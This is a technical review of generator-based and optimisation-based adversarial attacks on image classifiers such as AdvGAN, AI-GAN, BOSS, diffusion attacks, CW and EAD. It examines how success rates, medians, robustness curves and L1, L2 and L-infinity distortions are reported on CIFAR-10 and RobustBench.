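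The generator has to fool this classifier as well as the one under attack. With $p_t$ for the probability the attacked classifier gives the target label and $q_t$ for the probability from the discriminator's second branch, it maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_t(x + G(x,t))\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_t(x + G(x,t))\right] - \mathcal{L}_S$$

$\mathcal{L}_S$ is high when the first branch separates real and perturbed images well. The attack terms are cross-entropies, whereas AdvGAN uses logit gaps. The objective has no distance term, so Bai and colleagues limit the L-infinity size of the perturbation to 8/255 instead.

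The reported average success rates are 95.39% on ResNet-32 and 95.84% on Wide ResNet-34. Rates for individual target labels vary more on Wide ResNet-34, from 88.91% to 98.91%, than on ResNet-32, where they range from 94.34% to 95.90%. Some labels are therefore harder to reach on Wide ResNet-34 than its average suggests.

Bai and colleagues conclude that AI-GAN does better than AdvGAN in most cases. However, their table appears to swap AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 results, giving 99.3% for ResNet-32 and 94.7% for Wide ResNet-34. With the original figures, AI-GAN is ahead by 0.7 percentage points on ResNet-32 and behind by 3.5 points on Wide ResNet-34. Each attack leads on one network with either set of figures, so AI-GAN's clearer advantage on CIFAR-10 is that it needs only one generator.

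### Trained-once generators against defended networks

Both papers also tested defended networks. The attacker, who did not know about the defence, produced the images using the undefended network and then presented them to the defended one. The results therefore show how well the images transfer. A generator trained directly against the defended network might do better.

The table gives the success rates against networks that had gone through adversarial training with PGD.

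| Attack | ResNet-32, Xiao and colleagues | ResNet-32, Bai and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34, Xiao and colleagues | Wide ResNet-34, Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 21.4% | 0.02% | 13.9% | 0.00% |
| AdvGAN | 29.47% | 9.30% | 20.75% | 8.99% |
| AI-GAN | – | 9.57% | – | 9.91% |

The results for CW and AdvGAN differ more between the two papers than the attacks differ from each other within either paper. Details such as how the defended network was trained must account for much of this, so AI-GAN's small lead over AdvGAN is weak evidence that AI-GAN is the stronger attack.

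A targeted success rate close to 10% may not show that an attack works. AI-GAN draws its training targets from all ten classes. If the test targets were drawn the same way, about one in ten would be the image's true label, and a perturbation with no effect would still score almost 10%.

Later generators that are trained once are mostly designed for attacks that transfer to unknown classifiers. According to *NAT* (2025), most recent methods use a loss that pushes apart the embeddings of the original and altered images. An embedding is the set of values an image produces at an intermediate layer of a network the attacker has access to.

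### The BOSS algorithm

Alkhouri and colleagues start from one reference image $x_d$ and a desired output distribution $p_d$, which gives a probability for each class. They then look for an image $x$ that meets two limits:

$$1 - \text{SSIM}(x, x_d) \le \delta_s \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{JS}}(p(x), p_d) \le \delta_c$$

$p(x)$ stands for the classifier's ten probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon distance $D_{\text{JS}}$ compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

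$$D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the desired distribution gives "dog" a probability of 1, the distance is 0.56 when the classifier gives "dog" 50%, 0.23 at 90% and 0.07 at 99%.

This differs from both the minimum-norm and the fixed-budget problem, because likeness and output are both limits and neither is a quantity to optimise. The algorithm runs as follows:

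1. Draw a vector $z$ of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, and keep it fixed for the whole attack.
2. Feed $z$ to a generator $g$ with weights $\phi$, which outputs an image $x = g(z; \phi)$.
3. Feed that image to the classifier, whose own weights do not change, to obtain $p(x)$.
4. Adjust $\phi$ by backpropagation to lower the weighted sum of two losses, $\mathcal{L}_g(x, x_d) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_h(p(x), p_d)$.
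5. Update the weight $\lambda$.
6. Stop if the image meets both limits or the number of iterations has reached its maximum. Otherwise, return to step 2.

BOSS keeps the random vector fixed, whereas a GAN normally varies it to produce different images. All the information about the picture therefore has to go into the generator's weights. The training set consists of 80 copies of the same vector, and the attack needs no image other than the reference.

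The image loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the mean squared error between the two images, and the output loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the cross-entropy. Alkhouri and colleagues also tried Huber and log-cosh losses, which penalise large errors less than squared error does. BOSS uses SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, only in its stopping test and does not optimise it directly.

The initial $\lambda$ is 0.001, which offsets the large difference in scale between the two losses. A perturbation with an L2 length of 1.1 has a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A target probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, which contributes 0.0007 after multiplication by 0.001.

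### How BOSS updates lambda and when it stops

With $\lambda^0$ for the initial weight and $D$ for the current Jensen-Shannon distance, the update is:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \lambda^0 \frac{\delta_c}{D}\, \text{sign}\left(\frac{\delta_c}{D} - 1\right)\right)$$

If the output is too far from the desired distribution, $\lambda$ rises and the classifier's output gets more weight. If the output is within its limit, $\lambda$ falls and likeness to the reference image gets more weight. The table shows how much $\lambda$ changes for $\delta_c = 0.2$ and $\lambda^0 = 0.001$.

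| Current distance D | Within the limit | Change in lambda |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | +0.00025 |
| 0.4 | No | +0.0005 |
| 0.1 | Yes | −0.002 |

The weight $\lambda$ rises most slowly when the output is furthest from the desired one and falls quickly once the output is within the limit. If the output comes within the limit early, $\lambda$ can drop to zero, and the next step then optimizes only the likeness.

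BOSS stops at the first image that meets both limits, whereas CW and EAD keep searching for one closer to the original. The final distance for BOSS therefore depends on how strict the user made those limits. A stricter likeness limit might produce smaller changes but take more iterations or fail more often.

Anyone repeating the work needs to check what the reported limits mean. Alkhouri and colleagues give a limit of $\delta_s = 0.85$ for one MNIST experiment. Under their definition, this would allow any image with an SSIM of at least 0.15. The images had a mean SSIM of about 0.88, so 0.85 was probably the lowest SSIM allowed.

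### Targeted, confidence-reducing and boundary examples

The attacker sets the purpose of a BOSS attack only by choosing the desired distribution. The table shows three choices for a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat.

| Version | Cat | Dog | Each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (BOSS-T), with "dog" as the target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence-reducing (BOSS-C), with 60% for the true label | 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
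| Boundary (BOSS-B), between "cat" and "dog" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the targeted version is designed to cause a wrong label. The confidence-reducing version keeps the correct label but lowers its probability, which can defeat a system that ignores predictions below a confidence threshold. On MNIST, it lowered the mean probability of the true label from 99.1% to 66.7% and left accuracy at 98.1%. NewtonFool, an older attack, lowered the probability to 67.9% but reduced accuracy to 75.5%. However, its images had a higher mean SSIM, 0.97 compared with 0.88.

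The boundary version is meant to produce a tie between two labels, but the tie is usually only approximate. One ImageNet example received 54% for "red wine" and 39% for "espresso".

CW and EAD can't specify a distribution like this, because their loss depends only on the gap between two logits.

### What the NP-completeness theorem means

Alkhouri and colleagues prove that the BOSS problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given image meets both limits is quick, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find such an image in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

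The proof uses CLIQUE, a known NP-complete problem, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ points that all have lines to one another. For any graph, the proof constructs a small classifier and a black reference image with one pixel per point:

- The limit on the image, here a mean squared error, leaves room for at most $k$ fully lit pixels.
- The hidden layer has one unit for each point and one for each line. A point's unit is active if its pixel is lit, and a line's unit only if the pixels at both ends are lit.
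- The point units feed one output and the line units feed the other.

For $k = 4$, the desired distribution corresponds to four active points and six active lines. Four points have six lines between them only if every pair is connected. An image that meets both limits therefore exists exactly when the graph contains four points that are all connected to each other. A fast method for every BOSS problem would thus also solve CLIQUE.

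The theorem concerns the worst case, with an artificially constructed classifier and an output that must match the desired distribution exactly. Trained CIFAR-10 networks are much easier to fool. In Alkhouri and colleagues' comparison, CW, EAD and BOSS all reach success rates above 95%. The theorem also does not rank attacks, because it describes the problem rather than any method of solving it. BOSS is an approximate method and is not guaranteed to find a solution.

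### What changes when a network produces the image

An optimiser that works on pixels can change each one independently. BOSS changes weights, and a single weight can affect many pixels. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the 3,072 output values with respect to the generator's weights. For a loss $L$ and a small gradient step of size $\eta$, the image changes as follows:

$$\text{Step on the pixels:} \quad \Delta x = -\eta \nabla_x L$$

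$$\text{Step on the weights:} \quad \Delta x \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

The factor $JJ^{\top}$, which comes from the generator, enlarges image changes that need only small changes to the weights and shrinks those that need large ones. For example, if each weight affects a whole patch, changing a single pixel requires changing many weights so that their effects on other pixels cancel out. Such a generator would be poorly suited to the sparse perturbations that EAD looks for. The formulas are a simplification because BOSS and CW both use Adam, which rescales the steps.

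CW starts from the original image, where the distance is zero, while BOSS starts from the output of an untrained network and has to rebuild the whole image. Small errors can therefore remain even in areas where changes do not help the attack. This may be one reason BOSS's mean L2 distance is more than twice that of CW-L2 in the BOSS comparison.

A generator with many adjustable weights may still be able to reproduce almost any small image. An attack that can change only the input of a fixed generator is much more restricted. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes searching the inputs of a fixed GAN, which for CIFAR-10 consist of 80 numbers and a class. For any one class, the images the GAN can produce form a surface of at most 80 dimensions in a space of 3,072, so it probably can't reproduce most photographs in the dataset exactly.

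In *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm*, Wang, Enoch and Kim (2022) train an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and decodes it again. For each image, a genetic algorithm then searches for a change to the code that makes the classifier fail. The attack succeeded on all of the first 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

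The decoder does not return the original image exactly, even when the code is unchanged. Wang and colleagues measure the perturbation from the decoded image, not the original, so the perturbation measured in the search excludes the autoencoder's own error. The decoder can also produce an image that actually shows something else. One MNIST attack erased the upper part of a 9 until it looked like a 4, which Wang and colleagues say should count as invalid.

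*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) describes a generator that doesn't need an original image. It takes random noise, the class the picture should show and the wrong label the classifier should give. For CIFAR-10, Tsai retrained an existing GAN for a few epochs with an added attack loss. The loss ignores images that already receive the wrong label, because when it included them, the pictures started to resemble the class of that label.

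Tsai reports a higher success rate on a public CIFAR-10 challenge than the perturbation attacks had achieved, but acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair. Those attacks had to stay close to a given photograph, while a newly generated image has no original to measure distance from. Tsai also found some of the generated CIFAR-10 images unconvincing.

### Diffusion-based attacks

Most current work on unrestricted generator-based attacks uses diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it produces an image by starting from noise and removing a little at each step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers. Many of these attacks leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged and steer its output during denoising. These methods use a network trained once,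 on ordinary images, but run a new search for each attack.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, add the classifier's gradient at each step. If $\bar{x}_{k-1}$ is the partly denoised image at step $k$, the attack replaces it with:

$$\tilde{x}_{k-1} = \bar{x}_{k-1} + s\,\sigma_k^2\, \nabla \log p_t(\bar{x}_{k-1})$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the target label, $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance at step $k$, and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. The next denoising step removes some of the visible artefacts, and the attack then adds another small perturbation.

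The evidence on CIFAR-10 is limited. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier diffusion attack on it, using 100 denoising steps with one PGD iteration at each. A mask protects the main object by mixing a noisy copy of the original image into that region. The paper reports success rates close to 100% against some of the most robust models on RobustBench. This does not contradict those models' robust accuracy, because they defend against changes within a fixed distance and AdvDiffuser sets no such limit on the finished image.

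*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) perturbs only a short run of denoising steps, 20 out of 100 on CIFAR-10. With full access to the weights of two Wide ResNets, the attack had success rates of 63.55% and 61.48% at a setting of 8/255. Stopping the attack early raised them to 97.47% and 88.21%.

These figures are not directly comparable with AdvGAN's or AI-GAN's at 8/255. TAIGen's pixel steps add up to 8/255 within one denoising step, and the attack repeats them over several denoising steps, so the setting alone does not keep the finished image within 8/255 of the original.

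The other recent attacks used larger images. *ScoreAdv* covers ImageNet and CelebA, a dataset of faces. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) introduces APA, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of 1,000 images. Its attack has no access to gradients, so it estimates how to change the partly denoised image from the probabilities the classifier returns for slightly different versions of it. With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the mean accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%.

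| Attack | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser (2023) | Yes | CelebA, ImageNet |
| TAIGen (2025) | Yes | CelebA-HQ, ImageNet |
| ScoreAdv (2025) | No | CelebA, ImageNet |
| APA (2025) | No | ImageNet only |
| Chen, Cheng and colleagues' attack (2026) | No | ImageNet only |

Success rates from the last three attacks can't replace missing CIFAR-10 results because they come from different images and classifiers. A diffusion model that produces convincing large photographs may also do less well at 32×32 pixels. Roy and colleagues list the loss of quality in low-resolution images as an unsolved problem for TAIGen.

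## What a success rate counts

The AdvDiffuser and AdvGAN papers both report a success rate, but they count different things. AdvDiffuser's rate of almost 100% counts successful attacks however far the finished image is from the original, while AdvGAN's 94.7% counts only those within an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

### Success at any distance and within a budget

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful if it produced the target label, however large the change. This is success at any distance. Success within a budget also requires the size of the change to be at most $\varepsilon$. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, slightly simplified, the success rate within a budget is:

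$$\text{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_n \le \varepsilon]$$

$N$ is the number of images, and $d_n$ is the size of the successful change that the attack found for image $n$. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the attack fails on an image, $d_n$ is infinite and the image never counts as a success. Suppose an attack finds changes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 for four images and fails on a fifth. Its success rate is 80% with no limit on distance and 60% within a budget of 0.5.

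Papers also differ in which images they include. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that many papers require the classifier to label the original image correctly, but some don't. This choice can change the success rate by several percentage points. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labels 87.14% of unaltered test images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack. If images the network already got wrong count as successes with zero distortion, the success rate is 100% − 44.04%, or about 56%. Among only the images it originally got right, the rate is (87.14 − 44.04)/87.14, or about 49%.

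### Why iterative attacks reach 100%

Without a limit on distance, an attack can always succeed in principle, because it could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Even an L-infinity limit of 0.5 allows an attack to turn every image into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is wrong for nine-tenths of the CIFAR-10 test set. An untargeted success rate of at least 90% is therefore possible at that distance against any classifier.

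On an undefended network, iterative attacks succeed with much smaller changes than single-step attacks. They recompute the gradient after every step, so they can correct their direction until the label changes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that attacks with no limit on distortion should report distance, since their success rate should always be 100%. A lower rate usually means the attack was applied incorrectly.

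AttackBench tested two implementations of the EAD attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers. With no limit on distance, the Foolbox version succeeded on 100% of images and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version on 85.2%. Both were limited to 2,000 passes through the classifier, so the gap reflects the implementations and their default settings rather than the EAD method.

Attacks with a 100% success rate can also differ widely in quality. Among the L1 attacks in the same benchmark, Foolbox's PGD and the original implementation of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, both reached 100%. Their optimality scores, which measure how close an attack comes to the smallest known changes, were 0.56 and 0.91, respectively.

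### Best, average and worst case

A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 has nine possible wrong labels for each image, and some are much harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner report three cases:

- The best case uses the label that was easiest to reach for each image.
- The average case uses a wrong label chosen at random.
- The worst case uses the label that was hardest to reach for each image.

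An attack succeeds in the best case if it reaches at least one of the nine incorrect labels, and in the worst case only if it reaches all nine, because any label it fails to reach counts as the hardest.

Carlini and Wagner compared CW with older attacks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives the mean distance of the successful attempts and then the success rate regardless of distance.

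| Attack | Distance | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L2 | L2 | 0.17, 100% | 0.33, 100% | 0.51, 100% |
| CW-L-infinity | L-infinity | 0.0092, 100% | 0.013, 100% | 0.019, 100% |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.0078, 100% | 0.014, 100% | 0.023, 100% |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.015, 99% | 0.029, 51% | 0.34, 1% |

The fast gradient sign attack computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that favours the target label. Carlini and Wagner tried different amounts and kept the smallest that worked. Apart from any clipping, all these candidates lie on one straight line from the original image. Nine targets give nine such lines, and for nearly every image at least one line reaches its target label. A line aimed at a randomly chosen label reaches it about half the time, and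 all nine lines reach their targets for almost no image.

This attack's few worst-case successes, counted at any distance, have a mean L-infinity change of 0.34. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. Many of these successes are therefore probably not adversarial examples, because a person could no longer see the original object.

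The iterative gradient sign attack repeats the same kind of step many times with a smaller step size. It and CW-L-infinity both succeed every time, but they differ in how much they change the image. Iterative gradient sign made smaller changes in the best case, and CW-L-infinity made smaller changes in the other two. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear, matched CW-L2's 100% success rate, but its mean L2 change was 0.85, five times CW-L2's best-case figure.

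The best-case mean of 0.17 is probably a little low. Carlini and Wagner's network labelled about 80% of images correctly, and they note that the best-case attack doesn't need to change the rest, which are already mislabelled. If a fifth of the values in the average are therefore zero, the mean for the other images is 0.17/0.8, or about 0.21. The difference matters when comparing 0.17 with a mean from a paper that leaves out mislabelled images.

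### Averaging distance over successes only

A failed attack produces no distance to include in the mean, so Carlini and Wagner, like many others, average only over the successes. Attacks tend to fail on the images that need large changes, which means that failing more often can make the mean look better.

Their MNIST test of loss functions shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the mean L2 distortion and success rate for two losses, both used with the tanh change of variables.

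| Target label | Gap between logits (the one CW uses) | Gap between probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1.94, 100% | 4.55, 80% |
| Worst case | 6.03, 100% | 2.93, 18% |

In the worst case, the mean change for the gap between probabilities covers only 18% of the attempts and leaves out the hard ones. It is less than half the mean for the gap between logits, but this does not show that the gap between probabilities needs a smaller change. Its mean falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets get harder because the set of images shrinks. The mean over a fixed set could not fall, since the hardest label for any image takes at least as large a change as the easiest.

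An attack can even do worse than another on every image and still have the lower mean distortion. In this made-up example, attack B needs a larger change than attack A on every image where it succeeds, and it fails on the two hardest images.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean of successes | Median, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 4.6 | 3 |
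| B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Fails | Fails | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Some comparisons between attacks with unequal success rates are still valid despite the bias. In the average case on CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign attack had a mean distortion of 0.029 with 51% success, and CW-L-infinity had a mean of 0.013 with 100% success. Leaving out failures probably lowered the fast gradient sign attack's mean, but it was still the larger of the two, so CW's advantage is likely to be greater than these figures suggest.

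### Medians and full curves

The median avoids the problem if each failure counts as an infinite distance. It is then the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. In the example above, the median ranks A ahead of B.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) compares a new L2 attack with CW by median distortion. On an MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, the median was 1.15 for the new attack and 3.24 for CW. On their CIFAR-10 network, the new attack was only slightly better than CW.

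An attack that fails on 40% of images can have the same median distortion as one that never fails, and an attack that fails on more than half has no finite median. Medians are also hard to compare with success rates within a distortion budget, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the two as incompatible criteria. If one paper reports a median L2 of 0.4 and another reports 60% success within 0.5, readers know only that the first attack succeeds on at least half the images within 0.5, so either attack could be better.

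A curve of the success rate at every budget contains both figures. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends such curves because results at a few chosen budgets may not reflect how an attack or defence behaves overall. A minimum-norm attack like CW needs only one run per image, after which the researcher counts how many of the distances it found lie below each budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget, or a binary search for the smallest budget that works on each image. Carlini and colleagues also use the curve to check for mistakes, since it should never fall as the budget grows and should eventually reach 100%.

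The curve has a simple connection to the mean. For an untargeted attack, robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is $1 - \text{ASR}(\varepsilon)$, counting images that are already wrong as successes at distance zero. The area under the robust accuracy curve up to a largest budget $E$ is:

$$\int_0^E \left(1 - \text{ASR}(\varepsilon)\right) d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min(d_n, E)$$

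This measure is the mean distance, counting every failure and every change larger than $E$ as $E$. With $E = 10$, attack A in the example scores 4.6 and attack B scores 5.5, so the order is right again. The size of the gap depends on $E$, so the paper has to state its value.

Curves can also cross, and then the ranking depends on the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found this when comparing defences. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model was 70.3% accurate under their strongest set of attacks and another was 58.9% accurate. Beyond that budget the order reversed, and the second model had the slightly larger area under the full curve. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at different L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places.

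### How many images a comparison needs

A success rate on a sample is an estimate of the rate on all images of that kind. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 63 images, the observed rate is 95.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives the range of underlying rates that fit this result. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$, a sample of $n$ images and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is:

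$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 60 successes in 63 attempts, the interval is $(0.983 \pm 0.061)/1.061$, or about 87% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives an upper limit above 100%. Larger samples narrow the interval.

| Images | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
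|---|---|---|
| 63 | 95.2% | 86.9% to 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 93.7% to 96.4% |
| 10,000 (the whole CIFAR-10 test set) | 95.2% | 94.8% to 95.6% |

If a second attack succeeds on all 63 images, it leads by only three images, or almost five points. Because both attacks faced the same images, only those on which their results differ help rank them. If the attacks were equally good, each of the three images would be equally likely to favour either attack, and all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. It would take at least six such images, all favouring the same attack, to bring that probability below 5%, which in a sample of 63 is a gap of nearly ten points.

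These calculations cover only the choice of images. Another classifier, or another random starting point for the attack, could change the result further.

Recent papers still use samples to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests defences on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. It tests all its models on the same images, so the difference matters less for comparisons within the paper than for comparisons with the leaderboard.

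### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy at a fixed budget. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5, both taken from earlier work. The budget is meant to exclude any change that alters what the image shows.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a loss based on the gap between logits, scaled so that multiplying all logits by the same number makes no difference.
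3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, in its targeted version.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that does not use gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. The combined success rate is therefore at least as high as that of any single attack. Two attacks that each succeed on 60% of images could together succeed on 60% to 100% of them, depending on how many images both break.

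Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might break more images. For one CIFAR-10 defence, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Square Attack had broken many images that the gradient-based attacks had missed, which suggested that the defence was interfering with the gradients. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced.

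That column determines which entry ranks first. The leading entry at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is 73.71%, and it labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed this model first as of June 2026. The 75.28% that Bunzel found for the most robust model matches the second entry, which adds an operation called MeanSparse to the same network. MeanSparse therefore seems to add 1.6 points under AutoAttack. But an attack adapted to the operation, which replaces it with a smoother approximation when computing gradients, lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

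The leaderboard does not include every model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a vision transformer with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is above the leader's 73.71%, but the paper tests robustness mainly with AutoAttack, so a stronger attack could lower that figure.

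Scionis and colleagues tested how much AutoAttack misses by building sets of minimum-norm attacks that use up to 12,000 passes per image. At an L2 budget of 0.5, their attacks lowered robust accuracy by up to 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did on the CIFAR-10 models held out for testing. At 8/255, the results on those models differed by at most half a point, or five of 1,000 test images.

The standard budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is much less useful for comparing attacks on undefended networks, because any competent white-box attack will score close to 100%. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 0.0% at this budget, so AutoAttack succeeds on practically every image. CW-L-infinity's mean change in Carlini and Wagner's worst case was 0.019, well below the limit. Comparing attacks on these networks requires either a smaller budget or the full curve of success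 rate against budget.

The name "CW" in a fixed-budget table can also mean a different attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports accuracy under "C&W" with 30 steps and a maximum change of 8/255. This is probably PGD with CW's logit loss, a common variant that does not search for the smallest change. Its success rate measures how often the attack causes an error within the budget, and does not measure the distances that the original CW attack would reach.

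## Measuring the change by L1, L2 and L-infinity norms

An attack's success rate within a distortion budget depends on how the paper measures the size of the change. The three usual norms, L1, L2 and L-infinity, can give very different values for the same pair of images.

### The formulas and how they relate

For a change $\delta$ to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the norms are:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

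The sum inside the square root is at least the largest squared change and at most 3,072 times that. This gives:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{3072}\,\|\delta\|_\infty \approx 55.4\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

L1 is likewise at least L2 and at most 55.4 times L2. The lower limits apply when only one value changes, and the upper limits when every value changes by the same amount.

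| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 0.42, spread evenly | 23.3 | 0.42 | 0.0076, about 2/255 |
| L2 of 0.42, all in one value | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42, about 107/255 |
| 8/255 on every value | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The first two changes have the same L2, but the largest single change is 55 times as big in the second.

The two usual limits for CIFAR-10, an L2 of 0.5 and an L-infinity of 8/255, allow different sets of images. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but gives more than three times the permitted L2. If only one value changes, the L2 limit allows it to change by 0.5, which is about 16 times the permitted L-infinity.

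The factor of 55.4 applies only to 32×32 colour images. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so its factor is 388. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses this relation to pair an L-infinity budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of 5 for images of that size. On CIFAR-10, a change with an L-infinity norm of 3/255 has an L2 norm of at most 0.65. An L2 distance measured on larger images can therefore be larger than one measured on CIFAR-10 even if each value changed by the same amount.

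### CW and EAD under all three norms

Chen and colleagues used all three norms to measure the changes made by CW, EAD and several gradient-sign-style attacks. They drew 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images at random and gave each a random wrong label as its target, a setting called the average case. The network had Carlini and Wagner's architecture and no defence. Kappa was zero, and EAD used a $\beta$ of 0.001.

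The other attacks in the table are three versions of the iterative fast gradient method (I-FGM), which takes repeated gradient steps within a distance limit. Its L-infinity version is the iterative gradient sign attack. For each image, Chen and colleagues tried 1,000 limits with ten steps at each and kept the smallest that worked. I-FGM could therefore use 10,000 gradients per image, slightly more than the 9,000 for CW and EAD.

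| Attack | Success rate | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L2 | 100% | 13.62 | **0.392** | 0.044 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | **6.066** | 0.613 | 0.17 |
| I-FGM-L1 | 100% | 17.53 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| I-FGM-L2 | 100% | 17.12 | 0.489 | 0.054 |
| I-FGM-L-infinity | 100% | 33.3 | 0.68 | **0.018** |

No attack failed, so every mean covers all 1,000 images.

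EAD with the L1 rule has the smallest L1 distortion, CW-L2 the smallest L2 and I-FGM-L-infinity the smallest L-infinity, and each attack is designed to keep that norm small. Ranking CW-L2, the two versions of EAD and I-FGM-L-infinity by L-infinity gives the reverse of their ranking by L1. The same three attacks also have the smallest distortion in their own norms in the best and worst cases, so this result does not depend on how the researchers chose the target labels.

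I-FGM-L1 is an exception, because both CW-L2 and I-FGM-L2 produce changes with a smaller L1 norm. In its update formula, I-FGM-L1 divides the gradient by its L1 norm, while I-FGM-L2 divides it by its L2 norm. This changes only the length of the step, so the L1 version does not favour changing fewer values. An attack named after a norm therefore does not necessarily minimise that norm well.

Chen and colleagues also left out CW-L-infinity, which had a slightly smaller mean L-infinity distortion than the iterative gradient sign attack in Carlini and Wagner's own average-case test. I-FGM-L-infinity might not have come first if the comparison had included CW-L-infinity.

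### Why a smaller L1 comes with a larger L2 and L-infinity

A made-up example with four pixel values shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose an attack has to close a logit gap of 1.8, and raising the four values narrows the gap at constant rates of 4, 2, 2 and 1 per unit of change. The table gives the best solution for each norm.

| Norm to minimise | Changes to the four values | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
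|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | **0.45** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| L2 | 0.288, 0.144, 0.144, 0.072 | 0.648 | **0.36** | 0.288 |
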